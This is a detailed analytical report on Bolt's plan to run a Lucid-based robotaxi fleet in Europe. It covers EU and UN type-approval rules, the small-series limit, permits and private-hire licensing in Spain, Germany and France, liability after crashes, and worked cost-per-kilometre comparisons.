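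Eriksson argues that Regulation 2022/1426 deals with this uncertainty in three ways. It restricts where the car may drive, tests the behaviour of the whole system instead of the mechanism inside each part, and relies on road tests and monitoring after the sale. This reliance removes the boundary between testing a car and using it, so the public become subjects in a "continuously extended laboratory" while companies and regulators keep adjusting the technology and the rules.

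The European Commission says it added the manufacturer's own safety documentation to the tests because automated driving is complex, and it also requires data from cars in use. It wanted the technology to arrive soon as well. The Commission describes a "progressive but quick introduction", beginning with small numbers, in the explanatory text of its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 20.6.2022* (2022), which set the small-series requirements.

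Eriksson is right that approval leaves much of the uncertainty unresolved. But a stricter test before approval couldn't remove it, because no company can drive far enough in advance to prove a low rate of deaths. The criticism is stronger when it concerns who bears the risk, because that includes pedestrians in Madrid who, unlike passengers, never agreed to it. Publishing the safety reports would at least let outsiders judge how the experiment was going.

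The limit also keeps the experiment small at first. If 1,500 cars each drove 80,000 km a year and were as dangerous as the average German driver, they would be involved in about one death every two years. The full fleet of 25,000 would be involved in about eight a year. However, the limit applies only to new registrations each year, so a company could have 7,500 cars of one type on the road after five years.

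### What the limit does to the plan

Small series is a type-approval route for designs that carmakers produce in low numbers, and it exempts them from some rules that would be disproportionately expensive or wouldn't suit the vehicle. In 2022 the European Commission opened it to driverless cars, because much of vehicle law assumes that somebody is driving. For instance, new cars must now warn drivers who stop watching the road, which serves no purpose while a car is driving itself. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) therefore requires this warning in small-series driverless cars only while a person is driving.

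Under the exemptions, companies may register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type per year across the whole Union, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). If Bolt registered 900 cars of one type in Madrid and 600 in Berlin, it could register no more of them in Paris that year.

With one type, Bolt would need almost 17 years to register 25,000 cars (25,000 ÷ 1,500 = 16.7). If it started in January 2028, it would register the last car in the second half of 2044. To register them all by the end of 2035, it would need three types, because over those eight years one type allows 12,000 cars and two allow 24,000.

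The table shows how the number of types depends on the pace of deliveries. The last row is based on the same assumption as the earlier example, that the Lucid fleet triples every year until it reaches 25,000 at the end of 2035.

| Deliveries | Most cars in one year | Types needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Evenly from 2028 to 2035 | 3,125 | 3 |
| Evenly from 2029 to 2031 | 8,333 | 6 |
| Tripling every year until 2035 | 16,667 | 12 |

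The tripling fleet needs the most types but would reach the limit last. Bolt would register only about 620 cars in 2032, which a single type would cover. The limit would first matter in 2033, when Bolt would want to register about 1,850. If the limit still applied then and Bolt had only one type, it would have about 5,400 Lucid cars at the end of 2035 instead of 25,000. The limit therefore wouldn't stop Bolt from opening a service, even in several cities, but it would keep the fleet far below the announced size.

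Bolt's wider goal of 100,000 self-driving vehicles would be even harder to reach. If the total tripled every year until it reached 100,000, Bolt would add about 67,000 vehicles in the last year and would need 45 approved types to stay within the EU limit. Cars in London would not count towards the limit, since the United Kingdom is outside the EU and has its own approval system.

### What counts as one type

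Lucid can't get around the limit by giving each batch of cars a new name. The European Parliament and Council define a type as a group of vehicles that share certain listed features, and the group includes all its variants and versions. For passenger cars, the most important shared features are the manufacturer and the essential parts of the body structure.

A two-wheel-drive Cosmos and an all-wheel-drive Cosmos would normally be variants of one type, so they would share the limit of 1,500 cars a year. A different battery or interior wouldn't create a separate type either. But two cars with the same motors and electronics can belong to different types if their bodies are different enough. The law allows some different bodies with a common floor and front structure to count as one type, which saves carmakers work in ordinary approvals. Lucid would want them to count as separate types, so that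 each had its own limit.

Regulation 2022/1426 separately defines a type "with regard to the ADS", based on the driving system and on vehicle features that strongly affect it. A new arrangement of cameras could therefore require a new ADS approval, but it would not by itself create a new vehicle type with another 1,500 registrations a year.

Bolt could have to compete for registrations with Uber, which also plans to use Midsize cars. If both companies chose the same Lucid body for Europe, their cars would probably count towards the same limit, even though one fleet ran Nuro's software and the other Nvidia's. With an equal split, each could register 750 cars a year. Bolt would have good reason to ask that its contract include a share of the registrations as well as of production.

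Private sales could also use up the limit. The legal definition of small series counts all the vehicles of a type that reach the market, so if an authority regarded the robotaxi as a variant of the ordinary Cosmos, cars sold to families would count too. Lucid would have to persuade the authority that the robotaxi is a separate type, which would be easier if the body differed or another company completed the car.

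If three of Lucid's Midsize designs, including the Lunar concept, had different enough bodies, Bolt could register up to 4,500 Lucid cars a year, enough for the even schedule to 2035. But each model would need its own crash tests and sensor positions, and Nvidia's software would have to work on all three. Lucid has not yet put any Midsize model on sale, so developing three robotaxi versions to avoid the legal limit would be expensive.

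### What had changed by December 2026

The Commission meant the limit to be temporary. In 2022 it aimed to adopt requirements for unlimited series by July 2024, but it missed that date.

In March 2025 Pierfrancesco Maran, an Italian member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission for a new timetable. Its executive vice-president Stéphane Séjourné replied in May that the Commission would lift the limit for automated valet parking before the end of 2025. It would lift the limit for the other uses in Regulation 2022/1426, which include Bolt's, "by 2026" (Maran and Séjourné, 2025, *Supporting autonomous vehicles and innovation in the EU automotive sector*).

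In automated valet parking, the driver gets out at the entrance to a car park and the car finds a space by itself. The European Commission adopted technical requirements for it on 3 March 2026, including a top speed of 30 km/h. It said it started with valet parking because the technology was ready for large-scale production and because new United Nations rules on steering and braking allowed dual-mode cars with such systems to meet the ordinary requirements for a whole vehicle.

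Carmakers needed two acts to end the limit for valet parking. The first set these requirements, which have been in force since 24 March. In the second, the European Commission added valet parking to the framework law's table of requirements for cars in unlimited series. That change took effect on 22 June, almost half a year after the date Séjourné had given. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) presented the first act as the end of the limit.

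Robotaxis got no such entry. The June act covers valet parking and driver assistance, and no later act appears to have lifted the limit for driverless taxis. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, the Commission will almost certainly miss its second target too.

#### The United Nations rules

The United Nations has made more progress. On 24 June 2026 its World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree on common technical rules for cars, adopted the first global regulations for driverless systems. They are meant to spare manufacturers from having to meet different requirements in each country, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

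The main text for Europe is UN Regulation 185. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists passenger cars, buses and goods vehicles among the categories the regulation covers. The regulation's method resembles the EU's. Manufacturers need a safety management system and a safety case, which is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that the automated driving system (ADS) poses no unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

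The forum also dealt with older rules written for cars with drivers. GlobalAutoRegs reports that by June, experts had submitted 92 proposals to amend 88 existing regulations. Some of the proposals would accommodate cars without manual controls. A robotaxi without a steering wheel can't get ordinary approval while the steering rules are written for cars that have one.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026), the UN notifies the governments and the EU after the vote, and the regulation takes effect unless enough of them object within six months. The earliest possible date is therefore 24 December 2026. The EU then publishes the text in its Official Journal.

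Even then, the limit of 1,500 cars a year will not disappear automatically. EU law can adopt a UN regulation as a requirement or as an alternative to its own rules, but the table of requirements for unlimited series still has to cover driverless taxis. The UN rules make it easier to add them, because the Commission no longer has to write all the technical requirements itself.

The UN regulations also don't settle how much evidence is enough. The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, welcomed them but called them "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework" in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs records that Switzerland asked during the drafting whether authorities in countries that receive cars approved elsewhere would also have certain powers given to approval authorities. The answer matters to a city that has doubts about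 a robotaxi approved in another country.

#### The simplification law

The EU is also working on a law to simplify vehicle rules, COM(2025) 993. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend the framework law on type approval, but the first aims it lists concern electric vans and emission tests.

The version now before the European Parliament is more relevant to Bolt. It would make countries recognise each other's authorisations for testing and deploying automated vehicles, and would set common minimum requirements, according to the Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety* (2026). Three committees backed it on 4 November by 105 votes to 39, with 21 abstentions. The whole Parliament is due to vote in December on its position for negotiations with EU governments, which could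 still change the text or remove these provisions.

Mutual recognition could save Bolt much repeated work when it expands from Spain to Germany and France. It is not the same as ending the small-series limit of 1,500 registrations a year, which the reported text does not mention. The effect on the fleet's size would depend on whether "authorisations" included approval of the vehicle itself or only permission to operate it.

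### Ways past the limit

The simplest solution for Bolt would be for the Commission to treat driverless taxis as it treated valet parking, by adding them to the table for unlimited series and setting the remaining technical requirements, perhaps by referring to UN Regulation 185. The Commission made the change for valet parking without a new law from Parliament. It adopted one act after a committee of national experts gave its opinion, and another that Parliament and the governments could have blocked but did not have to vote for.

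The change may be easier to make for a car with a steering wheel. The UN rules on steering and braking that made valet parking possible apply to dual-mode cars in general, so a dual-mode Cosmos should need fewer exemptions than a Lunar without controls. Bolt and Lucid could improve their chances of early approval by keeping the wheel, though it would take up some space and cost some money.

Bolt might lose little if the Commission were another two years late, because Lucid's first self-driving Midsize cars will arrive in 2028 at the earliest and Bolt will probably start with far fewer than 1,500. The delay would affect Lucid sooner, because it has to plan its production for Bolt before it knows how many cars Bolt may register.

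Without a change in the rules, there are other lawful routes, but all of them are awkward for a fleet this large:

- **National small series.** EU countries may approve driverless cars under their own small-series schemes, which also have annual limits. If each country allowed 250 cars of a type a year, Bolt would need 13 countries to register 3,125.
- **Individual approval.** An authority can approve cars one at a time, and the framework law allows this for a vehicle "whether unique or not". At 3,125 a year, authorities would have to approve 12 or 13 cars every working day, and they would be likely to ask why Lucid wasn't seeking approval for the type.
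- **The exemption for new technology.** Article 39 of the framework law lets a country provisionally approve a design that existing rules can't accommodate. The Commission can then authorise approval for the whole EU, with or without a maximum number of cars.

The exemption could in principle cover the full fleet, but it would need broad political support. The committee of national experts involved may also vote soon on Tesla Assisted Driving. ETSC and others have resisted its approval even though the car still has a driver, and governments would probably be more cautious about thousands of cars without one.

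Approval covers only the vehicle, whichever route Lucid and Bolt take. The European Commission lets each country regulate how driverless cars operate in traffic and local transport, so an approved robotaxi can still lack permission to carry passengers in Madrid.

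## Permits in Spain, Germany and France

Even if Lucid's robotaxi has EU type approval, Bolt needs two more permissions to sell driverless rides in Madrid. The national traffic authority must allow the car to drive itself on the streets it will use, and the Region of Madrid must allow Bolt to charge for rides, a permission also required for cars with human drivers. Either authority can refuse even if the other has agreed.

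Madrid's city council may also require permits. In July 2025 Tesla published a video of its supervised driving system driving a Model 3 past the city's landmarks. *Driving the future* (2025), an article by the law firm WFW, reports that the city's head of mobility, Borja Carabante, said Tesla had neither the national authorisation nor the council's permits. He did not object to supervised pilot projects as such.

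### Spain's testing programme

Spain's Directorate-General for Traffic (DGT), part of the interior ministry, authorises tests of self-driving cars throughout the country. Its code, the *Framework Programme for Safety Assessment and Technology of Automated Vehicles* (2025), has three phases.

| | Phase 1: controlled tests | Phase 2: extensive tests | Phase 3: before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars at once | Up to 3 | Up to 10 | More than 10 |
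| Safety operator in the car | Always | Always | Only if the system's design requires one |
| Who may ride | The company's staff and technicians | Other people too | Other people, depending on the safety data so far |
| Where and when | Set roads at set hours | Wherever the system is designed to drive | Wherever the system is designed to drive |
| Insurance | €5 million | €10 million | €10 million |

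A company can apply directly for a later phase if its technology is mature enough. WFW reports that the DGT has three months to decide and that an authorisation lasts two years, after which the company can renew it. The DGT can suspend or withdraw it at any time, for example after a serious incident.

Most applicants need an independent assessment of the car and its driving system. They can avoid repeating this work if another country in the European Economic Area has already authorised similar tests with similar vehicles. Bolt's tests in Luxembourg probably won't help, because they use a different vehicle and driving system.

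Bolt will need an authorisation in Spain even while people do all the driving. The code covers trips in "conventional driving mode" that collect data for later self-driving, and it generally bars automated vehicles from the road without an authorisation, whether a person or the system is driving. If Bolt applied on 21 October, the day it announced the programme, the DGT would have until late January 2027 to answer.

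The limits on the number of cars could also slow data collection. The earlier example assumed 20 cars recording 40,000 hours in a year. If the DGT counted cars with human drivers towards the limit, Bolt would record 20,000 hours a year with ten cars in phase 2, or 6,000 with three cars in phase 1.

### The permit for WeRide and Uber

In September 2026 the Chinese self-driving company WeRide, Uber and the fleet operator AVOMO announced the first national permit in Spain for Level 4 passenger cars. Popa (2026), in *WeRide and Uber get Spain's first Level 4 driving permit*, reports that the permit lets them map the Madrid region, check routes and test whether the service is ready. They start with 20 WeRide vans, each with a specialist on board to supervise.

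It is unclear from the companies' announcement and the DGT's code which phase they are in. Twenty vans would fit phase 3, which is for fleets of more than ten. But the limits apply to each applicant, so two companies with ten vans each might also fit phase 2. In either phase, the permit is for testing and does not by itself let Uber sell rides.

The vans began by gathering information on signs, road layouts and the behaviour of other drivers. Lamor (2026), in *Los robotaxis en Madrid, un pulso entre tecnología acelerada y regulación lenta*, describes a test zone of about 25 km², equal to about 4% of the city's area, between the suburb of Alcobendas and Hortaleza, a district in north-east Madrid. Popa's report refers more generally to busy parts of Greater Madrid.

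The companies expected to start commercial rides by the end of 2026 if they met the remaining operational and regulatory conditions. That now looks optimistic. In November, *Madrid ensayará los coches autónomos entre dudas sobre accidentes, seguros y responsabilidad* (Hombrados, 2026) still described the programme as tests, with doubts about accidents, insurance and liability. The DGT had warned in September that reaching the market would take a long time, as Lamor reported.

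Bolt will also encounter Waymo in Madrid. Herrera Nieto (2026) reports in *Robotaxis sin conductor llegan a Madrid, Getafe y Alcobendas* that the DGT has authorised Waymo and Uber to test in those three cities. Waymo plans to start operating in Madrid in 2027, according to Caba Díaz (2026) in *El taxi sin conductor llega a Madrid*. Bolt could still be recording the city's streets when Waymo starts carrying passengers.

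### Private-hire licences in Madrid

Ride-hailing cars in Spain normally work under a VTC authorisation, a licence for private-hire cars with a driver. According to a document of the Asamblea de Madrid, the regional parliament, a national decree-law in 2018 restricted existing state authorisations to trips between municipalities but let current holders continue urban trips for four more years. A ride from the Puerta del Sol to Atocha stays inside one municipality, so Bolt needs the Madrid region's rules to allow it.

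In July, *Madrid se prepara para tener robotaxis este otoño* (Vallejo, 2026), citing the newspaper El Confidencial, described a plan under which robotaxis in Madrid would also need VTC authorisations. The Region would not issue any new ones. Companies would reuse existing authorisations, up to a limit of 100, and obtain an "additional authorisation for autonomous transport". The DGT certifies the vehicles, while the Region handles authorisations and insurance and divides the licences among operators.

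The extra authorisation is necessary because the ordinary rules assume that someone is driving. For instance, a regional order published in BOCM (2025), the Region's official gazette, requires VTC drivers to pass a test for a five-year permit, and a robotaxi has no driver who could take the test.

The limit of 100 would restrict Bolt far more than the EU's limit of 1,500 cars of a type per year. If Bolt, Uber, Waymo and the Spanish ride-hailing company Cabify shared the 100 equally, each would have 25 robotaxis. Even if Bolt got all 100, they would be 0.4% of its planned fleet. That is enough for a pilot, and the Region could raise the limit later, but Bolt can't count on an increase.

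Reusing authorisations would also be difficult for a large fleet. The Region had about 9,000 VTC authorisations in 2023, according to MiraCorredor's *La Comunidad de Madrid prepara la aprobación del primer Reglamento de VTC*. If Bolt wanted a tenth of its 25,000 cars in Madrid, it would need 2,500 authorisations, more than a quarter of the total. Companies with human drivers would already be using most of them and could ask a high price.

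Uber has an advantage here because its partner Moove Cars, the group that includes AVOMO, supplies the VTC authorisations. Vallejo reports that Uber owns 30% of Moove. Bolt would have to buy authorisations or find its own partner.

Taxi licences would be another route into the market, but city councils issue them. According to a draft ordinance, Ayuntamiento de Madrid's *Proyecto de Ordenanza por la que se modifica la Ordenanza Reguladora* (2025), councils must follow the Region's rules when they issue or change licences. The Region seems to be considering taxis too. On the day of the WeRide permit, Comunidad de Madrid (2026) announced that it would be the first in Europe with a service of autonomous cars and taxis. Driverless rides had opened to the public in Zagreb a month earlier, so the Region could at most be the first with a particular kind of service.

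### From data collection to paid rides

For Bolt, the way to a driverless taxi service in Madrid would look roughly like this:

1. Bolt applies to the DGT as a fleet operator, alone or in a consortium with Lucid and Nvidia. It files its insurance, a description of the cars and an assessment of their safety.
2. Staff drive the cars and record data.
3. The software drives, with a safety operator behind the wheel who has held a driving licence for at least two years. In phase 2, Bolt can also invite outsiders to ride.
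4. Bolt moves to phase 3 and shows that the system can manage without anyone on board. The DGT may still require a remote safety operator.
5. Bolt obtains VTC authorisations and the Region's additional authorisation, so that it can charge for rides. It could do this earlier and start with paid rides that have a safety operator on board.
6. To run the service permanently, Bolt needs cars with type approval and national rules that let them drive outside a testing programme.

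The last step depends on the Spanish government as well as on Bolt. A draft royal decree would change the general traffic and vehicle rules to allow fully automated cars. These cars would need type approval and a way for a remote operator to intervene, and their owners would have to report new software functions. But in September 2025 the DGT could not give WFW a date for adopting the decree, and a year later it was still issuing permits under the testing code.

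Under the draft, the authorities would still have up to two years after the decree takes effect to publish two manuals, one on how the cars must drive and another on how companies must prove compliance with traffic law. If the decree took effect in January 2027 and the authorities took the full two years, the manuals would appear in January 2029. Lucid's first self-driving Midsize cars could be ready a year earlier.

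### What taxi and private-hire drivers fear

Taxi drivers in Madrid went on strike for 16 days in January 2019 to demand tighter limits on ride-hailing cars, known in Spain as VTCs. Their position has since weakened. Spain had 5.8 taxis for every VTC in 2018 and has 2.2 now, according to Otero (2026) in *El transporte urbano entra en una nueva era con menos taxis*. Otero describes relations between the two trades as still difficult but much calmer than before.

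*La automatización de los vehículos para el sector del taxi* (2026), an opinion column in El Español this week, calls for regulation now and rejects "shortcuts" in automating the taxi trade, but it does not oppose the technology. Asking for regulation may be good tactics, because a trade that helps write the rules can ask for a share of the licences.

The Region's plan protects taxi drivers better than it protects VTC drivers. If a robotaxi has to use an existing VTC authorisation, the number of cars competing with taxis stays the same, but each robotaxi takes the place of a car with a human driver. If each of those cars has two drivers working in shifts, 100 robotaxis would replace 200 driving jobs and 2,500 would replace 5,000. The fleets would need people to clean, charge and supervise the cars, but probably far fewer than the number of drivers replaced.

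Taxi drivers could lose out even with the number of cars fixed. A robotaxi can work through the night without overtime, and if it is cheap to run, Bolt can lower its fares. Hombrados lists insurance, liability and the effect on jobs among the doubts about the Madrid tests.

### Germany

Germany has permanent rules for driverless cars, which gives Bolt a clearer legal path there than in Spain. In July 2021 it changed its Road Traffic Act to allow these cars in regular service, and an ordinance with the technical and procedural details followed in 2022. Each car needs an operating permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA). The responsible state authority must also approve the area where the car will drive, and the owner must register the car.

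The approved area is a legal limit, while the operational design domain is a technical one. Suppose Nvidia's software can handle all of Munich, but the Bavarian authority has approved only the streets inside the middle ring road. Bolt's cars would have to stay inside the ring. To add two districts, Bolt would ask for a larger area, and the authority would check whether the roads in those districts suit the car.

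The cars don't need a driver, but a person called the technical supervisor must be able to intervene from elsewhere. Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane and the robotaxi could pass it only by crossing a solid line. The steps would be roughly these:

1. The car stops safely, because it can't go on without breaking a traffic rule.
2. It suggests a manoeuvre, such as crossing the line at walking pace, and sends the supervisor enough data to judge the situation.
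3. The supervisor approves or rejects the suggestion.
4. If the supervisor approves it, the car carries out the manoeuvre by itself and can still brake for a cyclist.

Because the supervisor doesn't steer, a short loss of the mobile signal is less dangerous than it would be with remote driving. The car can stay where it is. The supervisor must also be able to switch off the driving system and must contact the passengers if the car has stopped for safety.

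One supervisor can look after several cars, so the cost of supervision depends largely on how often the cars need help. If Bolt had 1,000 cars in German cities, each driving 80,000 km a year and needing help once every 50 km, supervisors would get about 4,400 requests a day. At two minutes per request, that would keep six supervisors busy on average around the clock, and more during the evening rush. The 2022 ordinance also set demanding qualifications for supervisors, including a degree or similar training in a technical subject, so they would cost more than call-centre staff.

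Bolt would still need a licence under the Passenger Transport Act, usually from the city or district. Local authorities can limit the number of taxis, but they can't limit ordinary private-hire cars in the same way. Private-hire cars generally have to return to their base after a trip unless they already have another booking. A robotaxi that dropped someone at Munich airport and had no new booking might have to drive back into the city empty. A 2021 reform added a licence for services that pool several passengers in one car, which would suit some robotaxis better.

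Since December 2025, a separate German ordinance has also allowed remote driving, in which a person outside the car steers it, for a five-year trial period. Remote driving could help Bolt move a stranded car or deliver one to a customer, but the ordinance doesn't replace the permits for cars that drive themselves.

### France

France also has permanent rules, adopted in 2021 and in effect since September 2022. They cover automated passenger transport on set routes, such as a shuttle between a railway station and a hospital, or in set zones. Bolt's taxis would need a zone, such as a group of districts in Lyon. They could use any street inside it but couldn't take a passenger beyond it.

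The rules treat the car, the roads and the way the company runs the service as one system. The company must first show that the vehicle and its driving system are safe in general. It then prepares a safety case for the particular zone, which covers matters such as difficult junctions, maintenance and what staff do after a breakdown. A state-approved independent body examines the evidence before the service can open.

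Expansion within France would therefore get easier for Bolt with each city, but approval would never be automatic. If Bolt moved from Lyon to Paris, it could reuse most of the evidence about the car. It would need new evidence about the zone, because examiners could learn little about the roundabout at the Arc de Triomphe from a tram crossing in Lyon.

France requires remote oversight too. The person in charge can switch the system on or off, order or interrupt a manoeuvre, approve one that the car suggests, and change the route or the stops. These powers go a little further than the German supervisor's basic task of approving suggestions, but the automated system still does the driving. Staff need training and formal authorisation.

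Most experience under these rules comes from shuttles. In February 2025, for example, WeRide announced a permit to run a minibus with nobody on board at a business park near Valence, in south-east France. Bolt could begin with a separate permit for experiments, which the transport ministry grants.

Taxi and private-hire law would be harder to apply to robotaxis. French towns limit the number of taxi licences. Private-hire cars face no such limit, but the law describes them as cars *avec chauffeur* ("with a driver"), and the driver must hold a professional card. Before Bolt can open an ordinary ride-hailing service without drivers, the authorities will have to say which of these rules apply to it or write new ones.

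Nothing in the reported text of the EU's simplification law would give Bolt a VTC authorisation in Madrid or a taxi licence in Paris, even if the law makes countries recognise each other's authorisations.

### Who is liable after a crash

In all three countries, a cyclist knocked down by a robotaxi can claim directly from the car's insurer, without having to find out whether the fault lay with Lucid's brakes, Nvidia's software or Bolt's maintenance. The countries differ more in whom the law holds responsible for the crash.

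In Spain, the testing code makes the company that holds the authorisation ultimately responsible for safe operation, and treats the safety operator as the driver "for all purposes", whether that person sits in the car or in an office. This is reasonable for someone with a brake pedal and a clear view, but seems harsh for a remote operator, who under the same code doesn't drive the car and may have had no chance to prevent a crash.

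Spain's general law on motor accidents, from 2004, also holds the driver liable because driving creates a risk. If a robotaxi had no safety operator, it would be unclear who was liable in the driver's place, so permanent rules will have to specify this.

Germany avoids most of the problem because it already holds a vehicle's keeper liable for injuries, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. Bolt would be the keeper, since it intends to own and run the fleet. The law doubles the maximum liability for deaths and injuries in one crash from €5 million to €10 million for driverless cars. Bolt's insurance must also cover the technical supervisor, who can be liable for a mistake such as approving an obviously dangerous manoeuvre.

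French law gives especially strong protection to people outside the car. Under a 1985 act, a cyclist hurt in a crash can claim from the insurer of any motor vehicle involved, and would normally lose the claim only if the cyclist's own inexcusable error was the sole cause of the crash. France has also changed its criminal law so that, if someone is hurt or killed while the driving system is in control, the manufacturer can be guilty of negligent injury or manslaughter where a court finds it at fault. Lucid and Bolt would therefore have to consider carefully which of them becomes the legal manufacturer.

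Bolt or its insurer could try to recover the money from Lucid or Nvidia. A new EU directive on product liability will help injured people claim against such companies directly, because it expressly counts software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which would include all of Bolt's Midsize cars.

### The three countries compared

| | Spain | Germany | France |
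|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | DGT for driving; Region of Madrid for private hire; city councils for taxi licences | KBA for the car; state authority for the area; city or district for passenger transport | Transport ministry for experiments; approved independent body to examine a permanent service |
| Permit | Two-year test authorisation; permanent rules in draft | Operating permit for the car, plus an approved area | Safety case for the vehicle system and for each route or zone |
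| Human oversight | Operator in the car in phases 1 and 2; possibly a remote one in phase 3 | Technical supervisor, who approves manoeuvres and can switch the system off | Trained remote staff, who can also order manoeuvres and change routes |
| Licence | In Madrid, an existing VTC authorisation (limit of 100 in the July plan) plus an additional one for autonomous transport | Taxi, private-hire or pooled-service licence | Taxi numbers limited; private-hire rules assume a driver |
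| Liability | Company responsible for safe tests; safety operator counts as the driver | Keeper, even without fault, up to €10 million for deaths and injuries | Insurer of any vehicle involved; manufacturer can face criminal charges if at fault |

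## Bolt as owner and operator of the fleet

Most of Bolt's revenue is commission on rides in other people's cars, according to Sacra's *Bolt*, a profile by an investment-research firm. If Bolt takes 20% of a €10 fare, it keeps €2 and the driver gets €8, which has to cover the car, electricity or fuel, insurance and cleaning before the driver earns anything. If Bolt owned a robotaxi, it would keep the whole €10 but pay all the costs of buying and running it.

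Bolt would also take over jobs that drivers now do without being asked. If a passenger spills a milkshake on the back seat, a driver wipes it up or goes home early. In a robotaxi, a cabin camera would have to detect the spill or the next passenger would have to report it. Bolt would then have to take the car off the app, send it to a depot, pay someone to clean it and find another car for whoever was waiting. If each car needed this once every 100 days, a fleet of 25,000 would need 250 cleanings a day.

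Bolt has some experience of looking after vehicles. Its annual report for 2024 describes a rental business with electric scooters, e-bikes and a car-sharing service called Bolt Drive. The scooters may also explain why Bolt wants to own the robotaxis. *Bolt ft. Markus Villig*, a podcast page from Bolt investor Sequoia Capital, says that Bolt gained full control of its scooter service only when it developed its own scooters. But running scooters differs from running robotaxis, because a mistake with a scooter costs a few hundred euros and the renter steers it.

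Browning reported in November that Luxembourg is the first country where Bolt is trying out everything a robotaxi business needs, including fleet management and connecting the cars to its app. The trial has five cars and no passengers, so Bolt can learn how to organise a depot there, but not yet how to handle high demand.

### Bolt's finances

Bolt made its first annual net profit in 2025, 12 years after it was founded. The table uses figures from Via Baltica's *Estonia* for 2024 and Feedbagel's *Bolt reports first-ever annual net profit of €920,000 in 2025*.

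| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | €1.99 billion | €2.27 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | −€87.7 million | €19.5 million |
| Net profit or loss | −€102.6 million | €0.9 million |

Despite the large improvement, Bolt kept only about four cents of every €100 in revenue as profit. Its operations brought in €77 million in cash, which is a better guide than profit to what it could spend on cars.

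A tax case could use up that cash. In June 2026, Britain's tax authority won a €220 million court dispute with Bolt, according to *Bolt впервые закончил год с прибылью* (2026) in Деловые ведомости, an Estonian business newspaper published in Russian. The amount is almost three times Bolt's 2025 operating cash flow, though Bolt may already have paid or set aside part of it.

Bolt has raised $2.4 billion in total and was valued at $6.82 billion in 2025, according to Sacra (about €2.1 billion and €6 billion at the June 2026 exchange rate). Via Baltica reported that Bolt had planned to be profitable by 2024 and to list its shares in 2025. It became profitable a year late and has not yet listed. In November 2026 Villig was still discussing with Euronews whether the United States would be a more attractive place to list than Europe.

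### What a kilometre would cost

Bolt has not published a cost estimate for its robotaxis, so this example uses assumed figures, starting with a car that costs €60,000 and lasts 300,000 km. Lucid's target price is under $50,000 (about €44,000), and the import duty would add €4,400. That leaves €11,600 for the sensors, the computers and their installation, which may be too little.

The car drives 80,000 km a year, so it lasts just under four years. Passengers pay for 60% of that distance. For the rest, the car is driving to a pick-up, a charger or the depot.

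| Cost | Assumption | Per km | Per paid km |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Car | €60,000 over 300,000 km, no resale value | €0.20 | €0.33 |
| Interest | 8% a year on an average debt of €30,000 | €0.03 | €0.05 |
| Charging | 20 kWh per 100 km at €0.30 per kWh | €0.06 | €0.10 |
| Cleaning and parking | €4,800 a year | €0.06 | €0.10 |
| Repairs and tyres | €0.04 per km | €0.04 | €0.07 |
| Insurance | €4,000 a year | €0.05 | €0.08 |
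| Remote staff | One person per 50 cars, day and night, at €35 an hour | €0.08 | €0.13 |
| **Total (rounded)** | | **€0.52** | **€0.87** |

The total leaves out sales tax, Bolt's head office and any fee for Nvidia's software, none of which would be free.

The assumed distance is plausible for a successful service. In spring 2025, Waymo gave more than 250,000 paid rides a week with about 1,500 cars, or about 24 rides per car per day. At that rate, Bolt's rides would need to average 5.5 km to reach the paid distance in the example.

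For comparison, suppose a human driver has a cheaper car, which costs €30,000 and is driven the same 300,000 km. The car costs €0.10 per km, electricity €0.06, and repairs, insurance and cleaning together €0.10. The driver earns €12 an hour before tax and covers 20 km in an average working hour, which adds €0.60 per km. The total is €0.86 per km, or €1.43 per paid km if the same 60% of the distance is paid.

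In this example, a robotaxi is about 40% cheaper to run than a car with a driver. To cover the driver's costs and a 20% commission, the fare has to be €1.79 per paid km. Bolt keeps €0.36 of that today, and with a robotaxi at the same fare it would keep €0.92 after costs. 25,000 cars would drive 1.2 billion paid kilometres a year, so Bolt would keep about €680 million more, or 35 times its operating profit in 2025. It would probably have to pass much of this on to passengers through lower fares once Uber and Waymo had robotaxis in the same cities.

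### Which assumption decides the result

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The human driver costs €1.43 per paid km in every row except the last two.

| Change | Robotaxi, per paid km | Human driver, per paid km |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | €0.87 | €1.43 |
| The robotaxi costs €90,000 | €1.06 | €1.43 |
| It lasts only 150,000 km | €1.20 | €1.43 |
| It drives only 40,000 km a year | €1.22 | €1.43 |
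| Only 40% of its distance is paid | €1.30 | €1.43 |
| One remote worker for every 5 cars | €2.01 | €1.43 |
| The driver earns €13.90 an hour | €0.87 | €1.59 |
| The driver earns €4 an hour | €0.87 | €0.77 |

The result depends mostly on what a driver earns and how many workers a robotaxi still needs. The price of the car matters less, since it would have to rise to about €149,000 before the robotaxi lost its advantage over a driver on €12 an hour.

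In the example, the driver's pay is 70% of the cost of an ordinary ride, and pay varies widely across Europe. The minimum wage in 2026 is €13.90 an hour in Germany and less than €4 in Bulgaria, though it doesn't cover self-employed drivers. A robotaxi ride costs the same as an ordinary ride when the driver earns €5.20 an hour. In Sofia, cleaners and remote staff would also cost less, but the car would not. If cleaning and remote staff cost half as much there, a robotaxi ride would cost about the same as one with a driver earning €4 an hour.

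Villig told Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, that lower driver pay in many European cities makes it "much tougher for the unit economics of these robotaxis to be competitive". He considered this a bigger obstacle than regulation. Bolt is therefore likely to put its first large fleets in richer cities, which makes Madrid, Germany and France better candidates than much of eastern Europe, where Bolt began.

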